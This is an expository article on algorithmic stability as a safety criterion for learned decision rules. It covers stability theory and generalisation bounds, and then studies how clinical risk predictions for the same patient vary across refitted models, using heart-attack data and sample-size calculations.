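# Algorithmic stability as a safety criterion for learned decision policies

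## What it means for a learned decision rule to be stable

Algorithmic stability is the degree to which a learning algorithm's output stays the same under changes that ought to matter little, such as a change to one training record, a different random seed, or a small measurement error. Statisticians have studied it since the 1970s, mainly to explain why a rule that fits past data will also do well on new cases. It can also serve as a safety criterion for rules that make decisions about people or control machines, because a decision that a trivial change can reverse is hard to justify and test.

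In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regression models to predict whether a person would commit another crime. The models were all trained with the same procedure and differed only in which records were drawn at random from a single dataset. All 100 predicted that one person in the test set would reoffend, but they split roughly in half on another. The prediction for the second person depended on which records happened to be drawn, and a developer who trains only one model, as is normal practice, would not notice.

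A decision rule, or policy, maps the available facts about a case to an action. It often computes a score and compares it with a threshold, as the recidivism models do. "Policy" is the usual word when decisions follow one another over time, and an adaptive policy changes as new data or outcomes arrive. A perturbation is a small change to something the decision depends on. A refit is a model trained again by the same procedure, on a resampled dataset or with another random seed. A person's decision flip rate is the share of pairs of refits that give that person different decisions. It is about 0.5 for the person on whom the 100 models split evenly.

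The standard mathematical model for sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, such as a patient's blood pressure and current dose, and the policy picks an action a, such as raising the dose. The next state s′ occurs with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The step also yields a reward r(s, a), a number that measures how good the result was. The value of a policy is its expected total reward from a given starting state, usually with later rewards discounted. The modeller chooses which measurements make up the state, how long a step lasts and what the reward counts, and different choices can produce different policies from the same data.

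### Perturbations and measurements

A claim that a learned decision rule is stable must specify what changes and what is measured. The training data may change, because one record is dropped or replaced or a fresh sample is drawn. The random seed may change while the data stay fixed, which for a neural network alters the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The input to a trained rule may change, because a sensor is slightly inaccurate or somebody has tampered with it. A modelling assumption may change, such as the reward or the time step. Finally, the population may drift away from the one that supplied the data. For this kind of drift, *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines stability as the smallest change in the environment that makes performance worse than a permitted limit. The user then has to state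 how much deterioration is acceptable, which is easier than guessing how large a shift is plausible.

A change in arithmetic alone can alter a learned rule's decisions. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept a language model, its inputs and its thresholds fixed and changed only how the hardware rounded numbers inside matrix products. Out of 204,204 decisions, the coarser rounding flipped 41 on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only 38% of the records that flipped on at least one processor flipped on both.

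Stability can be measured in the loss (a number for how bad a prediction or decision was), the score, the decision, the allocation (how often an algorithm that repeatedly assigns options picks each of them) or the long-run value of a policy. A rule can easily be stable on one of these measures and unstable on another. For example, if two refits each misclassify 10% of people, with no overlap between the two groups, their average loss is identical, but with only two possible decisions they disagree about 20% of the population.

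In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network architectures, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. In statistical tests, only two of the 1,000 models performed significantly worse than the best in their group. Yet the share of cases on which the 50 models in a group did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one blood cell classifier to 50% for one breast ultrasound classifier.

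Scores can also change without changing decisions. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) reports a simulation in which a neural network was refitted on fresh samples of 500 patients. For people with a true risk above 0.9, scores ranged over 23 percentage points, but their decisions almost never changed because the threshold was near 0.53. Scores and decisions were both less stable for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5. Their scores ranged over 49 points when the training sample changed and 14 points when only the seed changed, and their true risk was close to the threshold.

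People who read the scores can also keep variation between models from changing decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models, trained on slightly different historical data, put over 70% of applicants in different score deciles. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Showing them the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers used the score as one input among many, with no threshold attached, so the result does not transfer to a system that acts on its scores directly.

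A population shift can change the loss from a decision without changing which decision is best, and the reverse can also happen. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) gives an example of each. If the loss from every option rises by the same proportion, the best choice stays the same. If the loss from one rejected option falls far enough, that option becomes the best choice even though the loss from the current choice has not changed. In a sequence of decisions, a slight change in the data can swap the recommendation between two actions with values of 10.00 and 9.99 and leave the long-run value almost unchanged. But if a perturbation independently changes each decision with probability 1%, then 63% of runs will contain at least one changed decision after 100 steps (1 − 0.99^100), and the value can differ a great deal where an early choice rules out later ones.

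A decision rule that is stable under one kind of perturbation may be unstable under another. A rule that grants loans to applicants with even file numbers uses no training data, so retraining cannot change it, but changing an applicant's file number by one reverses the decision. Another algorithm might refuse everyone if more than half of past borrowers defaulted and approve everyone otherwise. Errors on an application form cannot affect its decisions, but if exactly 5,000 of 10,000 past borrowers defaulted, one more default in the records reverses the decision for every future applicant.

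### From nearest neighbours to uniform stability

The oldest stability results concern nearest-neighbour rules, which classify a case by a vote among the k most similar past cases. These rules can fit any pattern, so theories that rate an algorithm by the range of patterns it can fit were not useful for analysing them. Rogers and Wagner (1978) and Devroye and Wagner (1979) instead studied how much the learned rule depends on any one example. Removing one of n past cases can change the label of a new case only if the removed case was among its k neighbours, which happens with probability at most k/n. With k = 5 and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.5%.

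Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, called a regression procedure stable if small changes in the data do not drastically change its equations (*Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, 1995). He found that picking a subset of the variables was unstable, while ridge regression, which keeps all the variables and shrinks their coefficients, was very stable. Breiman also counted neural networks and decision trees among the unstable methods. He proposed bagging, which averages the predictions of many models refit on resampled data and helps most when the procedure is unstable. Bagging is still used to reduce dependence on the random seed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) defines seed stability as a low probability that two seeds, on the same data, give predictions that differ by more than a set amount,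 and proves that bagging can achieve it.

The definition that became standard comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Let S be a training set of n examples and S∖i the same set without its i-th example. Write A(S) for the rule that algorithm A learns from S, and ℓ(A(S), z) for the loss of that rule on a case z. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

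for every training set S, every i and every case z. The repeated "every" makes this a demanding condition, since it covers the worst training set and the worst-placed person. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so a replacement can change the loss by at most 2β.

In return, β yields a guarantee about new cases. Let R be the expected loss on new cases and R_emp the average loss on the training set, and let the loss always lie between 0 and M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

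R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4nβ + M) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The gap R − R_emp depends on n independently drawn examples. Swapping one example changes R by at most 2β and R_emp by at most 2β + M/n, so no single example has much influence on the gap. A quantity that depends on many independent draws, and only slightly on each, is nearly always close to its average (McDiarmid's inequality makes this precise). The average gap is also small, because a training case and a new case come from the same source and differ only in that the algorithm has seen the training case. By stability, having seen a case changes the loss on it by at most 2β, so the average gap is at most 2β.

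All this would be idle if no useful algorithm had a small β. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that regularised algorithms do. These minimise the average training loss plus a penalty λ‖g‖² on the size of the rule g, and for a convex loss they satisfy

β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn).

Here σ limits how fast the loss changes with the score, and κ limits the size of the inputs. For a linear rule, κ is the length of the longest input vector, which tends to grow with the number of variables. Each example has weight 1/n in the training loss, so removing one moves the minimum only slightly. Increasing λ strengthens the penalty, which makes the minimum sharper and harder to move.

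With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, β is at most 1/2,000, or 0.0005. If M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the factor 4nβ + M in the guarantee is 21 and the square root is about 0.0122. The loss on new cases therefore exceeds the training loss by at most 0.26 with 95% probability. This guarantee is loose, even though the algorithm is very stable. With 100,000 examples, the bound on the difference would fall to about 0.08.

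The 2002 bound weakens quickly as β grows. At β = 1/√n, which is 0.01 in this example, it limits the gap only to almost 5, which is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved a bound of order √((β + 1/n) · ln(1/δ)), which is still informative at this β. Bousquet and coauthors improved on it in 2020 with a bound that grows like β + 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, as stated in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) shows that this bound can hardly be improved. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability analysis as one of the very few widely used ways to prove such guarantees.

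### What the definition leaves out

The main gap in uniform stability as a safety criterion is that it constrains losses and scores rather than the decisions people experience. With a yes-or-no output and a loss of 0 or 1, β can only be 0 or 1. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) explain in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* that if β is below 1, the algorithm returns the same rule for every training set. This is because replacing one example at a time can turn any training set into any other, and with this loss a change smaller than 1 is no change. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid the problem by using the score behind the decision and a smoothed loss that also penalises scores close to the threshold. The guarantee then holds for the score, but the decision for a person whose score is right at the threshold can still flip.

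The guarantee also covers only one example at a time. In the worked example, removing one record changes anybody's score by at most 0.0005. A refit on resampled data changes thousands of records at once, and after 2,000 removals the limit reaches a whole point. An algorithm with a tiny β can therefore still produce the kind of disagreement that Cooper and colleagues found.

Averaging over random seeds can hide unstable decisions. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to algorithms that use randomness. The usual definition of stability for such algorithms averages the loss over the seeds before comparing the two training sets. An algorithm that ignores its data and tosses a fair coin for each person has the same average loss whatever the training set, so its β is 0, but its decision flip rate is one half.

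Weaker definitions admit more algorithms, but some are too weak to be useful. One requires only that the overall error rate on new cases barely change when one training example is replaced. Kutin and Niyogi describe an algorithm that meets this definition by memorising the training cases and answering "yes" to almost every other case. If 30% of the right answers are "no", the algorithm makes no mistakes on the training cases but is wrong about nearly 30% of new ones.

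For a complicated algorithm, nobody may be able to derive β, and the natural alternative is to retrain it and measure how much its predictions change. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) proves that this approach has strict limits. Suppose an algorithm counts as stable if removing one training example changes its prediction for a new case by more than a set amount with probability at most 5%, and a tester accepts a 5% risk of certifying an unstable algorithm. Suppose also that the outcome is a real number, the tester has a single labelled dataset of the size used for training, and nothing is known about the algorithm's inner workings or the source of the data. The tester then has at most about a 5.3% chance of certifying even a perfectly stable algorithm. Refitting experiments can reveal instability and estimate how large it is, but they cannot certify stability without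 further assumptions.

### When only the input changes

Input robustness is the stability of one fixed, already trained rule when its input changes. The usual way to express it is a Lipschitz bound. A score function f is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. If a person's score lies a distance d from the threshold, no input change smaller than d/L can flip the decision. With L = 2, a threshold of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, the input has to move by at least 0.06. The decision itself jumps from "no" to "yes" at the threshold, so no finite L holds for it, and here again the guarantee protects people in proportion to their distance from the threshold. Zhang and Chu use the same reasoning for rounding errors: a decision can flip only if the error in the score is at least as large as the score's distance from the threshold.

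Training for input robustness can reduce algorithmic stability. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input within a distance ε of each training example. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) bounds the resulting gap between training loss and loss on new cases. One term in the bound shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, while another is proportional to ε and does not shrink with more data. With all constants at 1, ε = 0.03 and 10,000 examples, the terms are 0.0002 and 0.06, each multiplied by the sum of the training step sizes. This fits a familiar observation that, during adversarial training, an image classifier's accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising after its accuracy on perturbed new images has begun to fall. The conflict may not be inevitable, since *Uniformly Stable Algorithms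 for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) presents a variant of the method that is uniformly stable and requires no extra computation.

### Why stability matters for safety, and why it is not enough

An unstable rule can harm people arbitrarily. If a patient goes without treatment because training started from one random seed rather than another, no fact about the patient explains the outcome, and nobody can give the patient a reason for it.

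Instability also undermines testing. A developer usually tests one fit before deployment. If the next refit decides differently about many people, a good test result for the old fit is weak evidence about the new one. Among the imaging models of Lockfisch and colleagues, validation accuracy predicted test accuracy so poorly that picking the model with the best validation score was close to picking at random. For one breast ultrasound architecture, the accuracy of otherwise identical models differed by up to 16%.

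Instability also gives more power to an attacker who can slightly alter an input or plant records in the training data. In the worked example, where β is 0.0005, replacing one record changes the loss on any case by at most 0.001, so 50 planted records can change it by at most 0.05, whereas a single planted record might be enough to compromise an algorithm with no such limit.

Yet a stability requirement alone is easy to meet. A rule that refuses every applicant ignores its input, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and no measurement error can flip a decision. An algorithm that always returns this rule has β = 0 and a decision flip rate of zero, but it is not safe for people who need the loan or the drug. Too much regularisation causes the same problem, because β and all the scores go to zero as λ grows. The 2002 guarantee doesn't rule this out, because β limits only the gap between training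 loss and loss on new data, and a useless rule can have a high loss on both.

A decision rule can become more stable and more accurate at the same time. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a smaller network with a larger one for breast ultrasound, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. But they also found images that all the models misclassified in the same way. Finding such errors requires comparing the predictions with the correct diagnoses, because more refits would only agree on the same wrong answer.

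## Predicting death after a heart attack: the same patient under refitted models

The GUSTO-I trial compared four clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. Its records cover 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. Statisticians often use these records to test methods of predicting risk. They suit a study of stability because a researcher can train a model on a few hundred patients, as many medical studies do, and compare it with a model trained on all 40,830.

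A clinical prediction model uses a patient's measurements to estimate a risk, the probability of an outcome such as death. A doctor may compare the risk with a treatment threshold or discuss it with the patient. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, asked how much one patient's predicted risk would differ if the developers had recruited different patients from the same population. The perturbation is a new training sample, and the measurement is the change in predicted risk.

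### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which a model's predictions can be stable or unstable: the mean predicted risk in the whole population, the distribution of predicted risks, the mean predicted risk in a subgroup, and the predicted risk of an individual. They illustrated these levels with a simulation in which they knew everybody's true risk. The outcome had an overall probability of 0.5 and depended on one variable, but the training data also contained ten noise variables. They drew 1,000 training sets, fitted a LASSO logistic regression to each, and applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people. The LASSO penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets some to zero and so drops those variables.

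With 100 people in each training set, 95% of the models had a mean predicted risk between 0.42 and 0.58. The mean for a low-risk subgroup was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. For one person with a true risk of about 0.5, the predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With 5,000 people in each training set, the mean predicted risk stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, but a person with a true risk of 0.5 could still get a prediction about 0.1 too high or too low.

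Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so a model can look stable across a population even when its predictions are unstable for most people in it. An established formula gives a minimum sample size of 385 people for this simulation. At that size the models were fairly well calibrated, meaning that predicted risks roughly matched observed frequencies, but the same person's predicted risk still varied widely between models.

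### Refitting on resampled patients

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true risks and there is usually only one dataset. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, treats that dataset as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. Riley and Collins recommend the following procedure for a dataset of N patients.

1. Train the model on all N patients and record its predicted risk q̂ᵢ for each patient i.
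2. Draw N patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Repeat the whole training procedure on this sample, including any selection of variables and any tuning.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original dataset. Call the prediction of the b-th new model for patient i q̂_bi.
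5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B new models, with B at least 200.
6. Compare each patient's B new predictions with the original one.

The comparison uses the mean absolute prediction error,

MAPEᵢ = (1/B) · Σ_b |q̂_bi − q̂ᵢ|,

which can then be averaged over all N patients. "Error" is a slightly misleading name, because the formula measures the distance from the original model rather than from the truth.

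Riley and Collins first fitted an ordinary logistic regression with seven variables, including age, sex, blood pressure problems and previous heart attacks. On the full dataset the average MAPE was 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point. On a random subset of 300 patients, 21 of whom died, it was 0.03. That is a large error when the average risk is 0.07, and the error was much larger for some patients. For a patient with an original prediction of 0.5, the refitted models predicted risks from 0.1 to 0.8.

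The usual performance measures can miss this instability entirely. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) describes a LASSO model trained on 500 GUSTO-I patients. Its c-statistic was 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 of a model trained on the full dataset. The c-statistic is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died. Across the bootstrap models, 95% of the c-statistics lay between 0.77 and 0.82. Yet a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2 could get anything from about 0 to 0.8 in a refit, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 when training used the full dataset.

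The bootstrap can only resample patients in the original sample, so Riley and colleagues warn that it may understate the instability when that sample is small or unrepresentative. It also doesn't show how the model would behave in hospitals with different patients. Developers sometimes make choices by eye, such as the shape of a curve for age, which are hard to automate across 200 refits. As with any refitting experiment, a good result does not prove stability.

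### Why noise and extra variables make predictions unstable

To test the effect of irrelevant variables, Riley and Collins took data on 752 patients, 53 of whom died, and added 20 columns of random numbers to the seven real variables. A logistic regression with all 27 variables had an average MAPE of 0.038. The LASSO, which is meant to discard useless variables, lowered it only to 0.029. With the same number of patients and only the seven real variables, the LASSO's average MAPE was 0.019.

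Least squares regression shows where the instability comes from. Suppose the outcomes of n patients are

y = Xβ + ε,

where X is a table with n rows and p columns of variables, β holds the p true coefficients, and ε is independent noise with variance σ² for each patient. The fitted values are

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Multiplying out gives HX = X, so ŷ = Xβ + Hε. If the same patients had different noise in their outcomes, only Hε would change. Its covariance matrix is σ²HHᵀ, which equals σ²H because H is symmetric and HH = H. The variance of patient i's fitted value is therefore σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of H. Those entries add up to the trace of H, and since a trace does not depend on the order in which matrices are multiplied around a cycle, it equals the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, the p × p identity matrix. That trace is p. So the average variance of the fitted values is

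(1/n) · Σᵢ Var(ŷᵢ) = σ²p/n.

With n = 500, σ = 1 and p = 5, the average variance is 0.01, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. With p = 250, these rise to 0.5 and 0.71. Predictions for new patients vary more, because the model was not fitted to their measurements. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the average variance for new patients is σ²p/(n − p − 1). For p = 250 this gives a standard deviation of about 1, so a prediction from a model fitted to 500 patients is about as noisy as a single patient's outcome.

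The true coefficients β do not appear in the result, so a useless variable adds as much variance as a useful one. Either gives the fit one more way to follow chance patterns in the data, but a useful variable also explains part of the outcome, which reduces σ².

The formula works surprisingly well for the GUSTO-I models, even though they are logistic rather than linear. Death within 30 days is a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of about 0.07, so its variance is 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.065. Each model has p coefficients, one per variable plus an intercept. For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average MAPE should be roughly 0.8 · √(0.065p/n).

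| Patients | Coefficients | Predicted average MAPE | Measured by Riley and Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | 8 | 0.0029 | 0.0027 |
| 300 | 8 | 0.033 | 0.03 |
| 752 | 28 | 0.039 | 0.038 |

The same reasoning applies to random forests, which average many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into groups ("leaves") by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average outcome in each leaf. If the questions are fixed, a tree with L leaves is a least squares fit with p = L. With the software's default settings, which let trees grow until a leaf may hold a single patient, Riley and Collins measured an average MAPE of 0.047 on 752 patients and seven variables. Limiting each tree to three successive questions, and so at most eight leaves, reduced it to 0.019, the same as for the LASSO. The match with p = L is only approximate, because choosing the questions from the data adds instability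 and averaging 100 trees removes some.

Other routine choices made the predictions less stable. When Riley and Collins let the software choose the forest's settings from the data, stability was lower than with either fixed setting. When they held back 300 of the 752 patients to correct the forest's calibration, the average MAPE rose from 0.019 to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left for training.

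### What shrinkage gains and costs

Shrinkage makes predictions more stable by pulling them towards the average. In the least squares example, measure all outcomes from their average and multiply every fitted value by a factor c between 0 and 1. The variance falls to c²σ²p/n, but the predictions are now systematically too close to the average. If S is the average squared distance of the true values from their mean, the average squared error is

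c²σ²p/n + (1 − c)²S,

which is smallest at c = S / (S + σ²p/n).

When S = 0.5 and p = 250, the best c is 0.5, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.35 and the average squared error from 0.5 to 0.25. Half of the remaining error is bias. A patient whose true value is 1.4 above the average will get a prediction around 0.7 above it, however often the developers refit the model. With the same S and p = 5, the best c is 0.98, so there is little to gain.

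S and σ² aren't known in advance, so the amount of shrinkage must be estimated from the data, and it varies between refits, most of all in small samples. The LASSO also selects different variables in different samples. In the 27-variable test, the noise variables it kept and the important ones it dropped changed from one bootstrap sample to the next. Patients with an original predicted risk of 0.3 had refitted risks from about 0.1 to 0.6 with the LASSO, compared with 0.05 to 0.7 without a penalty.

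*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) shows the bias directly in a simulation where the true risks are known. The simulated models predict complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. With 75 women in the training set, the 95% range of a woman's predictions was 0.66 wide on average with ordinary logistic regression and 0.42 with ridge regression. But the ridge models' average calibration slope was 1.80. The ideal slope is 1, and a higher value means that the predicted risks are too close together.

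With 456 women, a forest of shallow trees was slightly more stable than ordinary logistic regression, with ranges averaging 0.21 wide for the forest and 0.25 for the regression. But the forest's predictions were further from the true risk, by 0.090 on average compared with 0.051 for the regression. A bootstrap test on real data would have made the forest look better, because it cannot measure how far predictions are from the true risk.

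*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) adds a stability penalty based on bootstrap samples to the training objective. On data that included GUSTO-I, the method gave more stable individual predictions than training without the penalty, and 20 bootstrap samples were enough for an improvement. It produces a single model that a doctor can inspect, unlike bagging, which also stabilises predictions but combines many models that may use the variables differently. As with any form of shrinkage, the strength of the penalty has to balance stability against flexibility.

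### Random seeds and decision flips

Miller and Blume compared the effect of a new training sample with that of a new random seed. They trained each type of model 100 times, either on new samples or on one fixed sample with new random seeds, and applied all the refits to the same 10,000 people. Their first measure is the width of the central 95% of a person's predicted risks,

Wᵢ = Q₀.₉₇₅ − Q₀.₀₂₅,

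where Q₀.₉₇₅ is the value that 97.5% of that person's predictions do not exceed, and Q₀.₀₂₅ is the equivalent for 2.5%.

Their other measure is the decision flip rate. Let d_bi be 1 if refit b puts person i's risk at or above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. With B refits there are B(B − 1)/2 pairs, so person i's flip rate is

Fᵢ = 2 / (B(B − 1)) · Σ_{b<b′} 1{d_bi ≠ d_b′i}.

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For large B, the flip rate is close to 2u(1 − u), where u is the share of refits that fall on one side of the threshold.

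Suppose a patient's predicted risks across refits follow a normal distribution whose mean is half a standard deviation above the threshold. Then 31% of refits put the patient below the threshold, and the flip rate, the chance that two independent refits fall on opposite sides of it, is 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or 43%. That is close to the maximum of 50%, even though most refits put the patient above the threshold. The standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data would put the mean one standard deviation above the threshold and lower the flip rate to 27%. Sixteen times as much data would lower it to about 4%. For a patient whose mean prediction is exactly at the threshold, the flip rate stays at 50% however much data there is.

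Riley and Collins use a slightly different measure, the share of bootstrap models that disagree with the original model. In this example it is 31% if the original model puts the patient above the threshold, and 69% if it puts the patient below.

Miller and Blume compared a logistic regression with 9 coefficients and a neural network with 34,381 on the GUSTO-I data. Both were about 93% accurate, but predicting that everybody survives is also 93% accurate, so accuracy was of little use for comparing them. The network's predicted risks varied much more between refits than the regression's, particularly for high-risk patients. Most of this variation did not change decisions, because those patients' predicted risks stayed well above the treatment threshold of about 0.07.

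Miller and Blume's simulations support a weaker claim than their conclusion that, in neural networks, new seeds alone can cause as much variation as new training data. For their larger network and people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, new seeds produced intervals 28% as wide as those from new data when the training set had 500 people. With 5,000 people, the proportion rose to 60%, with widths of 9 percentage points for new seeds and 15 for new data. More data reduced the variation between samples faster than the variation between seeds, so the seed matters relatively more in large datasets.

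In that risk group, the intervals for new seeds and new data matched most closely in a logistic regression trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients using small random batches of data. With 5,000 people, the interval was 10.5 points wide for new seeds and 11.4 for new data. A deterministic solver for the same kind of regression had no seed variation, and its interval for new data was 8.1 points wide. Here the training method caused much of the instability, and replacing it had almost no effect on accuracy.

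### Showing the uncertainty

Most risk calculators display a single number. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025) argues that developers should also report how uncertain each prediction is. A few tools already do this. For example, the CRASH calculator for head injuries gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that interval is high, so the uncertainty hardly matters. In contrast, a model trained on 500 GUSTO-I patients gave one heart attack patient a 24% risk of death, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

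Such intervals would help regulators and clinical guideline writers recognise models built on too little data. A doctor could order another test for a patient with a wide interval, or decide not to use the model. Hospitals cannot calculate the intervals from a published equation alone, so the article suggests that developers release more, such as all 1,000 bootstrap models.

Taking uncertainty into account can change the recommendation. The article describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average of his bootstrap predictions, which amounts to bagging, is 4.7%. The article favours using the average, which would mean no biopsy. Both estimates are so close to 5% that, by his own standard, the two options are almost equally good.

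Riley and colleagues do not want doctors to give every patient an interval by default. Members of patient groups told them they would generally want to know the uncertainty, but other research suggests that it can cause anxiety and is hard to explain. The uncertainty also matters more to some patients than to others. If a predicted cancer risk of 0.5% has an interval from 0.1% to 10%, a man of 85 with several other illnesses may reasonably ignore the upper end, while a healthy man of 40 may want another test.

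### How many patients are enough

Established formulas for the size of a training set aim at a precise average risk and little overfitting. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, offer a calculation for individual patients. It uses the log-odds of the predicted risk, ln(q̂/(1 − q̂)), the scale on which logistic regression is linear. For a patient with measurements x (a row of numbers beginning with 1 for the intercept), the variance is approximately

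Var(log-odds) = (1/n) · x I⁻¹ xᵀ.

The matrix I is the average information that one patient in the training set provides about the coefficients. Researchers can estimate it before collecting data if they have a rough model and know how common each combination of measurements is. The variance falls in proportion to 1/n, as σ²p/n does. It also depends on x and is larger for patients with unusual combinations of measurements.

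One example is a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no variables. The established formulas give a sample size of 453 patients. With that many, the 95% intervals for predicted risk would be 0.08 wide on average, but the interval for patients with the rarest combination of variables, whose true risk is 0.49, would run from 0.28 to 0.70. Making every interval at most 0.1 wide would take 9,126 patients.

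How many patients the study needs depends on the decision. If doctors offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, the whole interval from 0.28 to 0.70 is far above the threshold, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 patients adequate. Patients with a true risk close to 6% would still often get estimates on the wrong side of the threshold, but only an extremely large study could prevent that. If the treatment were expensive or had serious side effects and the threshold were 20%, patients with a true risk of 0.13 would too often get estimates above it, and the study would need about 1,224 patients.

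In another example, the established formulas give a required sample size of 511 intensive care patients for a model that predicts kidney injury. With that many patients, the individual intervals would be 0.17 wide on average, compared with 0.027 with an existing dataset of 20,413 patients. The average width can also differ greatly between groups. If the model included ethnicity and the training set had 795 patients, the average width would be 0.13 for White patients and 0.35 for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the dataset.

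These calculations assume an ordinary logistic regression. Later parts of the series cover time-to-event outcomes (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) and continuous outcomes (Whittle, Riley and colleagues, 2026). For other algorithms, researchers can choose a plausible true model, simulate thousands of training sets of a given size from it, train on each and measure the results. The pre-eclampsia study used this approach, and *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) presents a software package for it.

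Simulation also shows how much performance varies from one training set to the next, which matters because a developer normally has only one. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) gives a case in which 300 patients are enough for an average calibration slope of 0.9, but the slope of any single model could be far from that. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, a Bayesian form of ridge regression trained on 456 women had an average slope of 1.00, but a single model had only a 70% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising that chance to 90% required about 1,000 women.

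### When the average benefit is good

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue that benefit to the population is enough to justify a decision strategy based on a model, even if the model's predictions for individuals are unstable. Riley and Collins also accept that a model may help the population despite this instability. The pre-eclampsia simulation illustrates this with net benefit, which counts the patients a model rightly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily. With 456 women, ordinary logistic regression achieved 98% of the true model's net benefit, although the 95% range of a woman's predicted risks was 0.25 wide on average.

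This is possible because most flips happen where the choice makes little difference. Let t be the threshold risk at which treating and not treating are equally good. For a patient with true risk q, the expected gain from treatment is u(q − t), where u is the benefit of treating somebody who needs it plus the harm of treating somebody who does not. Patients at the threshold have the highest flip rate, but they lose nothing on average because their expected gain from treatment is zero. With a threshold of 0.10, a patient with a true risk of 0.12 who goes untreated in 40% of refits loses 0.4 × 0.02u = 0.008u on average.

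Flips do more harm when the patient's risk is further from the threshold. In the model trained on 500 GUSTO-I patients, some people with a predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15 to 20% chance of falling below a threshold of 0.1 in a refit. If their true risk is 0.2, a 17% chance of missing treatment gives them an expected loss of 0.017u, twice as much as in the previous example. The argument from small losses also assumes that the threshold suits the patient and that the predictions are right on average. Heavy shrinkage can make them wrong on average.

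The 98% figure also overstates how much the regression adds. In that simulation, 68% of the women had complications and the threshold was 0.5, so treating everybody would achieve 88% of the maximum net benefit. The regression therefore captured about four-fifths of the net benefit a model could add beyond that. With 75 women, it achieved 87.8%, no better than treating everybody.

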